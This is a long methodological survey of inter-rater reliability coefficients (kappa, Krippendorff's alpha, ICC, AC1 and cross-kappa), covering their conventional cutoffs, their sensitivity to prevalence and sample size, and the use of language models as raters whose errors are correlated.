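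The project continued for years, and *Violence profile no. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) describes its coding methods. Each year, the project recruited 12 to 16 coders and trained them for about four weeks. They worked in pairs, and two pairs independently coded each programme in the sample. Gerbner and colleagues considered simple percentages inadequate, so they calculated agreement with Krippendorff's formulas. They used the results to decide which data were acceptable and how to interpret them.

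In the year Krippendorff's textbook came out, Gerbner and colleagues, the research group that had first used alpha, published results based on some items with agreement well below the textbook's lower figure of .667. Agreement on a character's sex was .93 for the years 1969 to 1976, but agreement on socio-economic status was .567 for the same years and .525 in 1977. Agreement on the items in the project's main index of violence ranged from .65 to .86, which Gerbner and colleagues called high.

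An alpha of .80 means that coders disagree one fifth as often as they would by chance, and an alpha of .667 means one third as often. If 30% of television scenes are violent, two coders would disagree by chance on about 42 scenes in 100. Their alpha would be .667 if they disagreed on 14, and .80 if they disagreed on about 8.

The textbook gave at least one practical reason for wanting high agreement. According to Carletta, Krippendorff claimed that researchers often cannot find an association between two variables if agreement on both is below .70. This is the attenuation that Spearman described, and the connection is close because alpha is equivalent to an intraclass correlation when two coders make yes-or-no judgments. But attenuation grows gradually as agreement falls, so it does not explain why the cutoffs are .80 and .667.

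Artstein and Poesio quote Krippendorff's 1980 description of the .667 cutoff as "highly tentative and cautious". He was stricter in the 2004 edition, where he considered .80 the lowest alpha to accept for any serious purpose and added that even this "is a pretty low standard". This is slightly at odds with the view that the minimum depends on the purpose, unless .80 is only a floor and some purposes require more.

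In their 2007 paper, Hayes and Krippendorff treat the minimum acceptable alpha as dependent on the research problem. They estimate the probability that the true alpha, for all the articles the observers could have coded, is below a given minimum. They do this by bootstrapping, drawing thousands of new samples from the existing judgments and calculating alpha for each one. For the 40 election articles, 95% of these alphas fell between .71 and .81. The true value had about a 1% chance of being below .70 and about a 95% chance of being below .80. They conclude that the data would have a serious problem if the research required .80, but that the risk would be quite low if it required only .70.

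The minimum alpha a researcher should require depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. A political scientist who uses the ratings to decide which newspapers to study next loses some time if they are wrong. If a regulator used the same ratings to fine a newspaper for biased coverage, a mistake would harm people outside the study, and an alpha of .76 would be hard to defend. The bootstrap estimates the probability that alpha is below a given minimum, but the researcher still has to choose that minimum.

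Any such figure also applies only if the coders worked in a way that tests reproducibility. Krippendorff asks for at least three coders, chosen by criteria that others could apply, who work independently and follow fixed written instructions. Artstein and Poesio list common practices in computational linguistics that break these conditions, such as adding rules during coding, letting coders discuss hard cases, or using long-term collaborators who know the study's purpose. Coders working this way may well reach .80, but their agreement does not show that new coders given the same instructions would agree.

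### How the figures reached computational linguistics

Carletta's short paper brought the content analysts' cutoffs to computational linguists. They had begun to base their work on judgments about dialogue, such as where one topic ends and the next begins, but had no common way to show that the judgments were reliable. Carletta proposed that they adopt a coefficient called K, and reported that content analysts generally regarded values above .80 as good reliability and values between .67 and .80 as allowing tentative conclusions.

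Krippendorff's figures were for alpha, but Carletta applied them to K, which is Scott's pi extended to any number of coders. Joseph Fleiss had published that extension in 1971 as kappa. Carletta explained in a footnote that K and alpha were close enough for Krippendorff's remarks to hold, and called both kappa. That was reasonable for unordered categories, but a reader who skipped the footnote could easily think Krippendorff had set .80 and .67 as standards for Cohen's kappa, which he rejects as a measure of reliability.

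Carletta repeated Krippendorff's condition that the acceptable level depends entirely on the intended use, and added two warnings. First, coefficients from different studies are comparable only if the coders worked with comparable units. The same judgments about where a topic ends will give different values depending on whether researchers count the possible boundaries between clauses, words or speech sounds. Second, dividing up a conversation may be inherently harder than sorting newspaper articles by subject, so it was not yet clear whether the field could reach the same levels of agreement.

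Researchers adopted the cutoffs more readily than they heeded the warnings. According to Artstein and Poesio, computational linguists have tried ever since to get above .80 or, if they can't, above .67. Several schemes for classifying what speakers are doing in a dialogue, such as asking a question or giving an instruction, were considered reliable because they reached .80. One with 13 categories had a K of .83, and one with 42 had a K of .80.

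Artstein and Poesio's survey, written twelve years after Carletta's paper, gives a mixed judgment of the cutoffs. In their own projects, only values above .80 had ensured annotation of reasonable quality, so they consider .80 a good threshold if a field needs one at all. But they doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose. Some discourse studies had produced useful collections of annotated text with agreement of only about .70, and simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Carletta had shown that agreement is a poor guide to how well a machine-learning system can learn from the annotations. Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art", and they oppose making any particular value a condition of publication.

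Artstein and Poesio's strongest evidence against a universal cutoff comes from their own experiment. Coders read a dialogue and marked the earlier text to which an expression such as "that" referred. When Artstein and Poesio measured the position of the marked text from the start of the dialogue, alpha was .998. The coders nearly always chose text close to the expression, so their choices were only a few words apart in a long dialogue. When position was measured from the expression itself, alpha fell as low as .122, because those few words now made up most of the distance. Both values are correct, but they measure different aspects of the same judgments, and the .80 cutoff gives a researcher no basis for choosing which aspect to measure.

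A cutoff can also influence what researchers decide to code. Coders who match words to dictionary senses often confuse senses that differ only slightly, and the obvious remedy is to merge those senses. In a study of French nouns, Jean Véronis raised K from about .45 to .86 by doing this. The merged categories may be better if nobody needs the finer distinctions. But Artstein and Poesio caution that merging categories after the coding is not the same as running a new study with fewer categories. Merging them afterward resembles dropping items from a questionnaire until Cronbach's alpha reaches .70, since in both cases the researcher adjusts the measure to the data and then tests it on the same data.

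They would rather have researchers describe how many coders there were, whether they worked independently and what instructions they had, and print the full table of judgments. Readers can use the table to find poor agreement on a rare category, which an overall coefficient can hide. They also ask for an independent check on whatever the researchers later do with the annotations. This is more work than comparing one number with .80. They see the lack of consensus about what the coefficients mean as a main reason many in their field are reluctant to test reliability at all.

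### Putting values into words

Other authors have attached words to ranges of values, and the best-known scale for kappa comes from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. They labelled negative values "poor" and divided the values from zero upwards into steps of .20, labelled "slight", "fair", "moderate", "substantial" and, above .80, "almost perfect". The even spacing suggests that they chose round numbers for convenience, as nothing in the formula for kappa makes .40 or .60 a turning point.

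Artstein and Poesio report that many medical researchers find this scale appropriate, and it resembles the usual conventions for correlations, where values above .40 generally count as adequate. It is much more lenient than Krippendorff's rule, under which a value of .65, "substantial" on this scale, is too low for even a tentative conclusion. In a 2002 textbook on content analysis, Kimberly Neuendorf reviewed the proposed cutoffs and concluded that .90 would be acceptable to everyone and .80 in most situations, but that there was great disagreement about anything lower.

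James finds that the Landis and Koch scale is still the usual convention for kappa and alpha in language research, though it is not universally accepted. Wong and colleagues criticized it in 2021, arguing that fixed thresholds are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks. They proposed repeating the annotation and using the results as a benchmark.

Koo and Li's bands for intraclass correlations (ICCs), which van der Ben and colleagues adopted, are "poor" below .50, "moderate" from .50 to .75, "good" from .75 to .90, and "excellent" above .90. At an ICC of .50, real differences between the items contribute as much variance to the scores as error does. At .75 they contribute three times as much, and at .90 nine times as much. These ratios are easy to remember, but they do not show that three-to-one is good enough for any particular use.

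The label also depends on whether the coefficient describes a single rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. James lists six versions of the ICC, three for each case. If a single rater's scores have an ICC of .50 and the raters' errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an ICC of .75 for the average of three raters and .90 for the average of nine. A study could therefore accurately report the same raters' work as barely moderate, good or excellent, but someone who plans to use one rater needs the single-rater ICC.

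### One coefficient under each scheme

A coefficient of .58 from real data shows how much the schemes differ. For the third SENSEVAL, one of a series of exercises in matching words to their senses, coders chose dictionary senses for English words in context. Mihalcea, Chklovski and Kilgarriff reported in 2004 that the coders agreed on 67.3% of the choices and that K averaged .58. The table shows how each scheme would classify .58, although Koo and Li's bands are for numerical scores and would apply only if the .58 were an ICC.

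| Scheme | Written for | Reading of .58 |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch, 1977 | Kappa | Moderate agreement |
| Krippendorff, 1980 | Alpha | Too low for tentative conclusions |
| Neuendorf, 2002 | Coefficients in content analysis | In the range where experts disagree |
| Artstein and Poesio, 2008 | K and alpha | Below .80, the value they would choose if they had to set one |
| Koo and Li, 2016 | ICC | Moderate reliability |

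Researchers could call this result "moderate" or discard the data, and cite a respected source for either choice. The same is true of the agreement between Kim and colleagues' experts, with kappas from .481 to .663. The lowest value is moderate and the highest substantial on Landis and Koch's scale, but all of them are below the .667 cutoff.

The schemes differ partly because they have different purposes. "Moderate" only describes a value, whereas Krippendorff's rule is for deciding whether to draw conclusions. For the SENSEVAL data, that decision depends on the conclusion. Two coders disagreed about nearly one word in three, so a single coder's labels are not reliable enough for someone who needs the right sense of each word. But someone comparing how often "interest" refers to money in newspapers and in novels could tolerate many errors, as long as the coders made them equally often in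 both.

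## Why the same coefficient means different things on different data

A coefficient describes one set of judgments about one set of items, though cutoffs and verbal bands lead people to think of it as a property of the raters or their instructions. Two raters can work equally carefully on two sets of items and get .80 on the first and .45 on the second, because one category is rarer in the second set or its items are more alike. A fixed cutoff is therefore much harder to reach on some data than on others.

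### Ninety agreements in a hundred

Suppose two raters mark each of 100 television scenes as violent or not violent, and agree on 90. They agree that 45 scenes are violent and 45 are not, and each rater marks five more as violent that the other does not. Both raters use each category half the time, so they would be expected to agree on half the scenes by chance, and kappa is (.90 − .50) ÷ (1 − .50), or .80.

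In the second version, the raters agree that 5 scenes are violent and 85 are not, and they again disagree five times in each direction. Each rater now marks 10% of the scenes as violent. Chance agreement is .10² + .90² = .82, and kappa is .08 ÷ .18, or .44. The raters disagreed about ten scenes both times, but the first result meets the .80 cutoff and the second is too low even for tentative conclusions.

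Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called this a paradox and described a second one, that kappa can rise when the raters' habits differ more. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, illustrate both with coders who classify what speakers mean by "okay". Two coders who agree on 90 of 100 uses have a kappa of about −.05 if they never agree on a case of the rarer meaning. Two others agree on only 65, and their kappa is .27 if they choose each meaning at similar rates but .42 if one coder strongly favours one meaning. Di Eugenio and Glass would like to say that coders who agree on 90 cases are in substantial agreement, however common each meaning is.

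The first paradox does not depend on choosing an odd table. Suppose each rater classifies 95% of violent scenes correctly and 95% of non-violent ones, and that the raters make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of scenes whatever the mix, but kappa falls as violent scenes become rarer:

| Scenes that are violent | Agreement | Kappa | "Violent" marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
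| 50% | 90.5% | .81 | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | .61 | 68% |
| 5% | 90.5% | .45 | 50% |
| 1% | 90.5% | .14 | 16% |

The raters are the same in every row, so comparing the kappas would badly mislead a researcher who wanted to know how good they were. The last column matters more to someone who wants to use their marks, and it also gets worse as kappa falls. When only 1% of scenes are violent, even a low error rate on the harmless scenes produces about five wrong "violent" marks for every correct one.

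### Repairs to kappa

In a companion article, Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for each category. The figure for a category is twice the number of items that both raters put in it, divided by the total number of times the raters used it. In the second version of the television example, it is 10 ÷ 20, or .50, for "violent" and 170 ÷ 180, or .94, for "not violent". These figures show that agreement is much lower for "violent", which a kappa of .44 does not show. Di Eugenio and Glass thought the method produced too many numbers to give a general picture.

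They preferred a 1993 proposal by Byrt, Bishop and Carlin to report kappa along with two adjusted versions of it. One removes the effect of the raters' different habits and equals Scott's pi. The other removes the effect of prevalence. It is twice the agreement minus 1, which is .80 in both versions of the example, and with two categories it is the same as the old coefficient S. Reporting it alongside kappa is useful because a large gap between the two is a sign that the low kappa comes mainly from a rare category. It would be odd to replace kappa with it, though, because it assumes that half of all television scenes are violent.

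Kilem Gwet proposed a different model of chance in 2008. In Gwet's model, raters guess only on some of the items, and they guess by tossing a coin, so half of their guesses agree. Gwet estimates how often guessing occurs from how evenly the raters use the categories. If p is the share of judgments in one of two categories, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the categories are equally common and approaches 0 when one of them dominates. Expected agreement is half of that:

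expected agreement = 2p(1 − p)

AC1 puts this figure for expected agreement into the same formula as kappa. When 10% of the marks are "violent", expected agreement is 2 × .10 × .90 = .18, and AC1 is (.90 − .18) ÷ (1 − .18), or .88.

| Both "violent", split, both "not violent" | Agreement | Kappa | Twice agreement minus 1 | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 10, 45 | .90 | .80 | .80 | .80 |
| 5, 10, 85 | .90 | .44 | .80 | .88 |
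| 0, 10, 90 | .90 | −.05 | .80 | .89 |
| Raters who each mark a random 5% "violent" | .905 | .00 | .81 | .90 |

AC1 avoids the paradox, but its model of chance can be badly wrong. The raters in the last row of the table never look at the screen, yet they get the highest AC1. The model treats heavy use of one category as a sign that raters seldom guess, but they may just have a habit of choosing it. AC1 is reasonable if independent evidence shows that the raters paid attention and could recognize the rare category. Without that evidence, a high AC1 on very uneven data shows little more than a high percentage of agreement would.

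Statisticians have not settled on a replacement. Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, examined how much coefficients shift when the mix of categories changes. They favour AC2, which extends Gwet's AC1 to ordered ratings, and a coefficient by Brennan and Prediger that corrects for chance in the same way as S. *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients* compares 20 coefficients on four public data sets, including one in which six psychiatrists diagnosed 30 patients. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that different coefficients gave significantly different results on the same data, and that complaints about kappa and alpha have grown since 2013. Some researchers have responded by reporting only the percentage of agreement, which doesn't account for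 agreement by chance.

### Krippendorff's reply

Like kappa, alpha falls when one category is rare. Krippendorff denies that this is a paradox. He considers the low value correct because the data then contain little evidence that the raters can tell the categories apart. *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006) describes alpha as a measure of the reliability of coding data, not of the raters. If every rater marks every scene as non-violent, agreement is 100%, but alpha is 0 by definition.

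In that extreme case, raters who have never marked a scene as violent may be excellent judges who saw only harmless scenes, but the data would look the same if they had stopped paying attention. Krippendorff wrote in 2004 that such data could be produced by "broken instruments or by coders who fell asleep". Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2004) respond to this remark in *A Call for Standardization in Content Analysis Reliability*. Two of the three had done the coding themselves, after extensive pretesting that led them to expect little variation on many variables. They knew that nobody had fallen asleep, and they concluded only that the characteristics in question were rare.

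Both sides have a point, and which one matters depends on the conclusion being drawn from the data. In the second version of the television example, each rater marked 10% of the scenes as violent, which is decent evidence that violence is uncommon. But they agreed on only 5 of the 15 scenes that at least one of them called violent. That is good reason to distrust the data for identifying which scenes are violent, and kappa or alpha reflects this problem better than the 90% agreement does.

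Under Krippendorff's definition, an alpha near 0 can mean that the raters were guessing or that they saw too few examples of the rare category to show whether their ratings are reliable. A cutoff rejects both data sets, although the first needs better instructions or training and the second needs more examples.

Rare categories can require very large samples. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the software ATLAS.ti, gives a rule of thumb that each category should have enough codings to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two raters each put a share p of the items in a category, they will agree on it by chance about p² of the time. To satisfy the rule, a category with half the items needs a sample of 20, one with 10% needs 500, and one with 1% needs 50,000. The 100 scenes in the example would yield only one chance agreement on "violent".

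An easier solution is to add extra violent scenes to the sample. This makes it easier to tell whether the raters recognize violence, but it also raises the coefficient. The raters who are right 95% of the time would get a kappa of .81 on a sample that was half violent, compared with .45 on a random sample of television with 5% violent scenes. Hayes and Krippendorff require the items in a reliability test to be at least approximately a random sample of the data the researcher will use. By that standard, the .81 would not show that the marks on ordinary television were reliable. A study that adds rare cases should therefore report how common they are in the sample and in the full data.

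### The spread of the items

Numerical scores have the same problem. Their reliability falls when the items are more alike, even if the raters are just as precise.

Suppose a teacher marks essays out of 20, with errors that have a variance of 1. In a mixed group of pupils, the true scores have a variance of 9, so reliability is 9 ÷ 10, or .90. The same teacher then marks the essays of a few finalists in a competition, whose true scores have a variance of only 1. Reliability is now 1 ÷ 2, or .50. The standard error of measurement is one point in both groups. Psychologists call this effect restriction of range, and they can estimate its size if the error variance stays the same:

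new reliability = 1 − (1 − old reliability) × (old observed variance ÷ new observed variance)

In the example, the observed variance falls from 10 to 2, and the formula gives 1 − .10 × 5, or .50.

A fixed cutoff therefore requires more precise marking when the essays are similar. For a reliability of .80, the error variance can be at most a quarter of the true variance. The typical error can then be up to 1.5 points in the mixed group but only half a point among the finalists. A researcher can also make a scoring procedure look more reliable by adding a few very bad essays and a few very good ones. Likewise, scores of feature labels would be less reliable among labels that had already passed a filter than among all the labels, even if the scorer's errors were the same size.

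The lower reliability of .50 is still useful to a jury that has to rank the finalists, because it reflects how hard they are to put in order. If scores and errors follow normal curves, the teacher will put two randomly chosen essays in the wrong order about one time in four among the finalists, compared with one time in ten in the mixed group. Someone who only needs each mark to be within two points of the true score can use the standard error, which is the same in both groups.

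Prevalence can be seen as the same problem for yes-or-no ratings. If a share p of scenes are violent and the raters score them as 1 or 0, the variance of the true scores is p(1 − p). That is .25 when half the scenes are violent and .0475 when 5% are. When a category is rare, raters have few real differences between items to detect.

### What forty items can show

Even with the same raters and the same kind of material, a coefficient varies with the sample of items. Suppose two raters agree on 36 of 40 scenes, with the two categories equally common. Their kappa is .80. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of .095, and therefore a 95% confidence interval from .61 to .99. The true value could be too low for tentative conclusions or close to perfect. The table gives approximate intervals for both versions of the television example, with the proportions held constant:

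| Number of items | Categories equally common, kappa .80 | One category at 10%, kappa .44 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | .61 to .99 | −.01 to .90 |
| 100 | .68 to .92 | .16 to .73 |
| 400 | .74 to .86 | .30 to .59 |
| 1,000 | .76 to .84 | .35 to .54 |

The intervals in the last column are wider because kappa there depends mostly on the few items in the rare category. Adding items does not always narrow them. The statistics site AgreeStat points out that, for any number of items, two raters can produce a pattern of ratings that gives kappa a standard error above .31. In one such pattern, both raters call one scene violent, only one rater calls a second scene violent, and both call all the other scenes non-violent, however many there are. Kappa is then about .67, and that value depends almost entirely on the first two scenes.

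These errors are large enough to decide whether a study passes. If two raters have a long-run agreement of 85%, which is a kappa of .70 when the two categories are equally common, they will agree on at least 36 of 40 scenes, and so reach the .80 cutoff, in about one sample in four. Raters whose long-run kappa is exactly .80 will miss the cutoff in more than a third of samples. To be 95% confident that the true kappa was above .80, a researcher would need the raters to agree on all 40 scenes.

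More raters can narrow the interval. In Hayes and Krippendorff's election example, five observers made 159 judgments, which formed 239 pairs. The interval of .71 to .81 is about a quarter as wide as the one for two raters and 40 scenes, though the election example's ordered ratings also make the two intervals hard to compare. The election interval is probably too narrow, because the bootstrap draws pairs separately, while five judgments of the same article form ten pairs that share judgments and all depend on how difficult that article is. The method as Krippendorff later described it also keeps the expected disagreement fixed, on the ground that it is generally more stable. Keeping it fixed is less safe when a category is rare, because a few more or fewer cases would change the expected disagreement considerably.

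Reporting an interval, or the probability that alpha is below the minimum, is still much better than reporting only that alpha is .81 and the cutoff is .80. But these intervals show how much alpha might vary with a different sample of items, not with different raters.

### A second group of raters as the benchmark

Instead of a fixed scale, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose repeating the rating with other people and using the result as the benchmark. They treat reliability as specific to an experimental set-up, so a value of .40 has to be compared with what a similar set-up produces on the same task.

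Their method begins with ordinary agreement within each group of raters. They then add a new coefficient for agreement between the groups, which has the same form as kappa:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between groups ÷ expected disagreement between groups)

Cross-kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement between two groups of raters. To find the observed disagreement, a researcher pairs each rater in one group with each rater in the other and counts how often they disagree about the same item. The expected disagreement comes from pairing the two groups' judgments across all items, whether or not the items match. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) gives an example with four items and two groups of two raters. A quarter of the 16 pairs of judgments about the same item disagree, as do 43.75%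 of the 64 pairs across all items, so cross-kappa is 1 − .25 ÷ .4375, or .43.

A low cross-kappa can mean that the groups see the items differently or just that the individual raters are inconsistent. To separate the two, the method divides by the agreement within the groups:

normalized cross-kappa = cross-kappa ÷ √(agreement within group 1 × agreement within group 2)

This closely resembles Spearman's correction for attenuation. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog interprets the result roughly as the correlation between the groups' combined ratings. Two invented data sets show how it can reverse the verdict of a fixed cutoff:

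| | Agreement within the groups | Cross-kappa | Normalized cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set A | .40 and .45 | .38 | .90 |
| Data set B | .80 and .80 | .48 | .60 |

Data set A fails the .667 cutoff in both groups. But its raters agree with raters in the other group almost as well as with those in their own, so the groups seem to respond to the same thing, and averaging more raters should produce useful scores. Data set B passes at .80 in both groups, although each group has partly developed its own idea of the categories, which checking only one group would not reveal.

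Wong and colleagues applied the method to facial expressions, for which nobody can look up the right answer. They published about 4 million judgments from raters in three cities, so readers can compare agreement within each city with agreement between cities. They argue that the method can measure the quality of data sets produced by many hired raters.

The comparison also removes much of the prevalence problem, because all the coefficients come from the same items. If both groups consist of the raters who are right 95% of the time, agreement within and between the groups falls from .81 to .14 as violent scenes become rarer, but the normalized figure stays at 1. Most "violent" marks are still wrong at .14, so a normalized value of 1 does not mean that a single rater's marks can be trusted.

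Dividing by low agreement values can also give unreliable results. If agreement within both groups is .10 and cross-kappa is .12, the normalized figure is 1.20, which is impossible for a correlation, and small changes in the sample would change it greatly. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog recommends bootstrapping to measure this uncertainty. The method also requires a second group to rate the same items.

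The choice of the second group also affects the result. Colleagues from the same office will probably reproduce the first group's ratings more closely than people in another country, and a difference between countries may reflect a real difference in how people read faces. If the second group is made up of experts, the comparison can test validity, although experts also make mistakes and disagree with one another. The researcher still has to decide whether .90 is close enough, but can now base that decision on how well the results carry over to a particular group.

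## Random and systematic disagreement between raters

A rating depends on the rater as well as the item. Rater dependence is how much a score would change with another rater from the population the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. The researcher has to name that population, which might be trained coders, ordinary readers of English or current language models.

Random differences between raters average out over enough raters or items, but systematic differences may not. Most agreement coefficients mix the two. Krippendorff criticized this in *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) and proposed separate measures of each to report alongside alpha.

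### Inconsistency, strictness and different readings

Raters often disagree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 online workers label 200 short texts, for instance as offensive or not, and label them again two weeks later. On average, a worker gave the same answer both times for 74.2% of the texts, while two different workers agreed on 66.7%. If random inconsistency were the only source of disagreement, workers would agree with each other about as often as with themselves. Inconsistency alone could therefore account for roughly three quarters of the disagreement between workers. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these texts, so both percentages would probably be higher for ordinary ones. In an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed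 with themselves.

Raters can also be consistent but differ in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. The strictest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient model's. Yet the models' correlations with human marks were all between .47 and .56, so a researcher who compared only correlations would have thought the models nearly interchangeable. On a set of English essays, two trained people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the strictest and most lenient of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. The extremes of 11 raters would usually be further apart than two raters, but the standard deviation of strictness was also 8 to 15 times as large for the models as for the people.

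Adding or subtracting points can correct a constant difference in strictness between raters, but not disagreement that comes from reading the task differently. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), people and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews. One interviewer had said "oh my god, that's a lot", and the interpretation was that the interviewer was astonished. The people gave it an average of 4.89 out of 5 for quality. Claude gave it 2 out of 5 for faithfulness, explaining that the sentence added information "not explicitly stated". Another interpretation stayed close to the speaker's topic but conveyed little. The people gave it an average of 2.22, and Claude gave it 5. Adding a constant could not make the two sets of scores agree, because the people judged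 whether an interpretation captured what the speaker meant, while Claude gave higher scores to interpretations that stayed close to the speaker's words.

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, shows how much raters still disagree when they are equally strict. Lin combined 11 models with various prompts and scoring rules to make 880 raters, and applied each to 189 interviews. On average, two reasonably accurate raters disagreed on 40% of the participants about whether they passed the screening threshold for depression. When each rater had to select the same number of participants, the disagreement fell to 18%. Differences in strictness therefore caused more than half of the disagreement, but the raters also ranked the participants differently by how depressed they were.

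### Simulated coders

Researchers rarely have correct labels for real texts, so it is hard to tell how much harm disagreement does. Reidsma and Carletta solved this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) by simulating the texts, the coders and the use of the data. Computational linguists mostly use hand-coded data to train programs that label new material, so the simulation tested how coders' mistakes affect such a program.

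Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 artificial cases. Each had one observable property with five possible values and one of five correct labels, which were about equally common. The property predicted the label weakly in some versions of the data and very strongly in others. They then replaced some of the labels with mistakes, making 200 versions in which the kappa between two equally careless coders ranged from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the cases with flawed labels and tested it twice on the other 1,000, once against the flawed labels, which are all a real researcher would have, and once against the correct ones.

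In the first experiment, the coders made random mistakes. The network did better against the correct labels than against the flawed ones, even when kappa was very low. Random mistakes contain no pattern to learn, so the network learned the real relationship. The usual test scores the network against the coders' labels, so its correct answers counted as errors wherever the coder was wrong. A researcher using that test would have underestimated the network, and one who insisted on a kappa of .67 would have thrown away useful data.

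In the second experiment, the coders overused the rarest of the five labels. The network learned this bias along with the real relationship between the property and the label. The test labels had the same bias, so repeating the coders' mistakes counted as correct, and below a certain kappa the network looked more accurate than it was. That kappa was about .55 when the property predicted the label very strongly. With moderate and strong relationships, results were inflated at kappas that the field considers tolerable, and with the weakest relationship they could be inflated even at kappas above .80.

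Real coders have habits like this. Reidsma and Carletta's example is "yeah" in a conversation, which can express agreement or just show that someone is listening. A coder may favour one reading throughout. Real data will contain both habits and random slips, and a simulation with one property and one kind of habit can't show how often the habits do serious damage. It does show that a kappa of .80 doesn't rule out such damage. Reidsma and Carletta also note that Krippendorff's argument from attenuation applied only if the disagreement was random.

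They suggest taking only the items two coders disagree on and testing whether one coder's labels are related to the other's. If one coder keeps choosing "yes/no question" where the other has "rhetorical question", the test should reveal it. The test can't work with only two categories, because one coder's answer on a disputed item then determines the other's. For yes-or-no judgments, a researcher can compare how often each coder says yes and check whether the disputed items have anything in common.

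### Krippendorff's conditions

Researchers can prevent some shared habits by choosing and instructing coders carefully. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff distinguishes stability (whether a coder would produce the same data again), replicability (whether other coders would produce them independently from the same instructions) and accuracy (whether the data match a trusted standard). Since such standards rarely exist, he recommends testing replicability. This requires fixed written instructions and independent, replaceable coders, with enough of them to reflect the diversity of the people who will have to understand the data. The researcher must also describe any training or shared understandings well enough for someone else to reproduce them.

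Agreement rises for the wrong reasons if the coders are close acquaintances, have a stake in the result, receive thorough but undocumented training, or settle doubtful cases by consensus. A textbook page from eCampusOntario nevertheless recommends having coders "code together, at the same time" to overcome problems of reproducibility. This may well produce better data, since two people can catch each other's slips, but it violates the requirement that coders work independently.

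### Raters with the same training

Language models meet some of these conditions better than people do. Separate runs of a model cannot exchange information, and the prompt records all the instructions. But a model's training also shapes how it interprets those instructions, and outsiders usually know little about that training. This training resembles the thorough, undocumented training that Krippendorff warns about.

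Copies of one model have all of this training in common. Agreement between two runs of the same model is evidence of stability, and it is easy to get. When Sunkavalli turned off the randomness in the models' word choice, the cheaper models reached reliabilities of .90 to 1.00 with a single scoring per essay. That is enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether the same model would repeat its scores, but it gives no information about other models and possibly little about the next version. Scores fell by an average of 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and another model became unavailable during the study, so even the condition that raters be replaceable can fail.

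Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted any departure from their majority as an error. The average correlation between the errors of two models was .39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent raters:

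effective number = number of raters ÷ (1 + (number of raters − 1) × average correlation of errors)

For the nine models, the effective number is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × .39), or about 2.2. Adding models with equally correlated errors could never raise it above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent raters of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. Item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Human annotators are not fully independent either, but Kohli's effective number for them on the same data was 5.8.

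Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern in judgments about which of two AI responses was better. Ten raters, made from five small models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent raters would have been. Adding weaker models to a group of leading ones made the errors more independent, but the majority vote of the three leading models was right more often (93.3% of cases) than that of a mixed group of 11 (91.5%). The effective number of raters therefore measures how much they duplicate one another, and a small group of similar but accurate raters can still be the better choice.

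Models that run separately satisfy Krippendorff's condition of independence, which is about procedure. Averaging also requires uncorrelated errors, and these models' errors are correlated. In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) write that misclassification by computational tools "is never unstructured". That is slightly too strong, since random word choice adds some noise to a model's ratings, but researchers should have evidence before treating a model's errors as noise.

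### Generalizability theory

Reliability, as defined at the start, treats all error as one quantity. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits it by source. The researcher first chooses what to measure, such as the quality of essays. Anything else that could have been different, such as the rater or the occasion, is a facet. If every rater scores every essay several times, an analysis of variance can estimate how much each source contributes. The table shows the result for Sunkavalli's 12 models, which each scored every essay three times:

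| Source | What it means | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | Some essays score higher with the models in general | 60% |
| Raters | Some models are stricter with all essays | 17% |
| Essay × rater | Particular models favour particular essays | 15% |
| Repetition | The same model gives the same essay a different score | 8% |

The essay-by-rater row is an interaction, an effect that depends on the particular combination of essay and rater. It corresponds to differences in how raters read the task, while the row above it corresponds to strictness and the row below it to inconsistency. Adding facets adds interactions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) covers students, writing tasks and raters, which gives three main effects, three two-way interactions and a remainder that mixes the three-way interaction with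 any other error.

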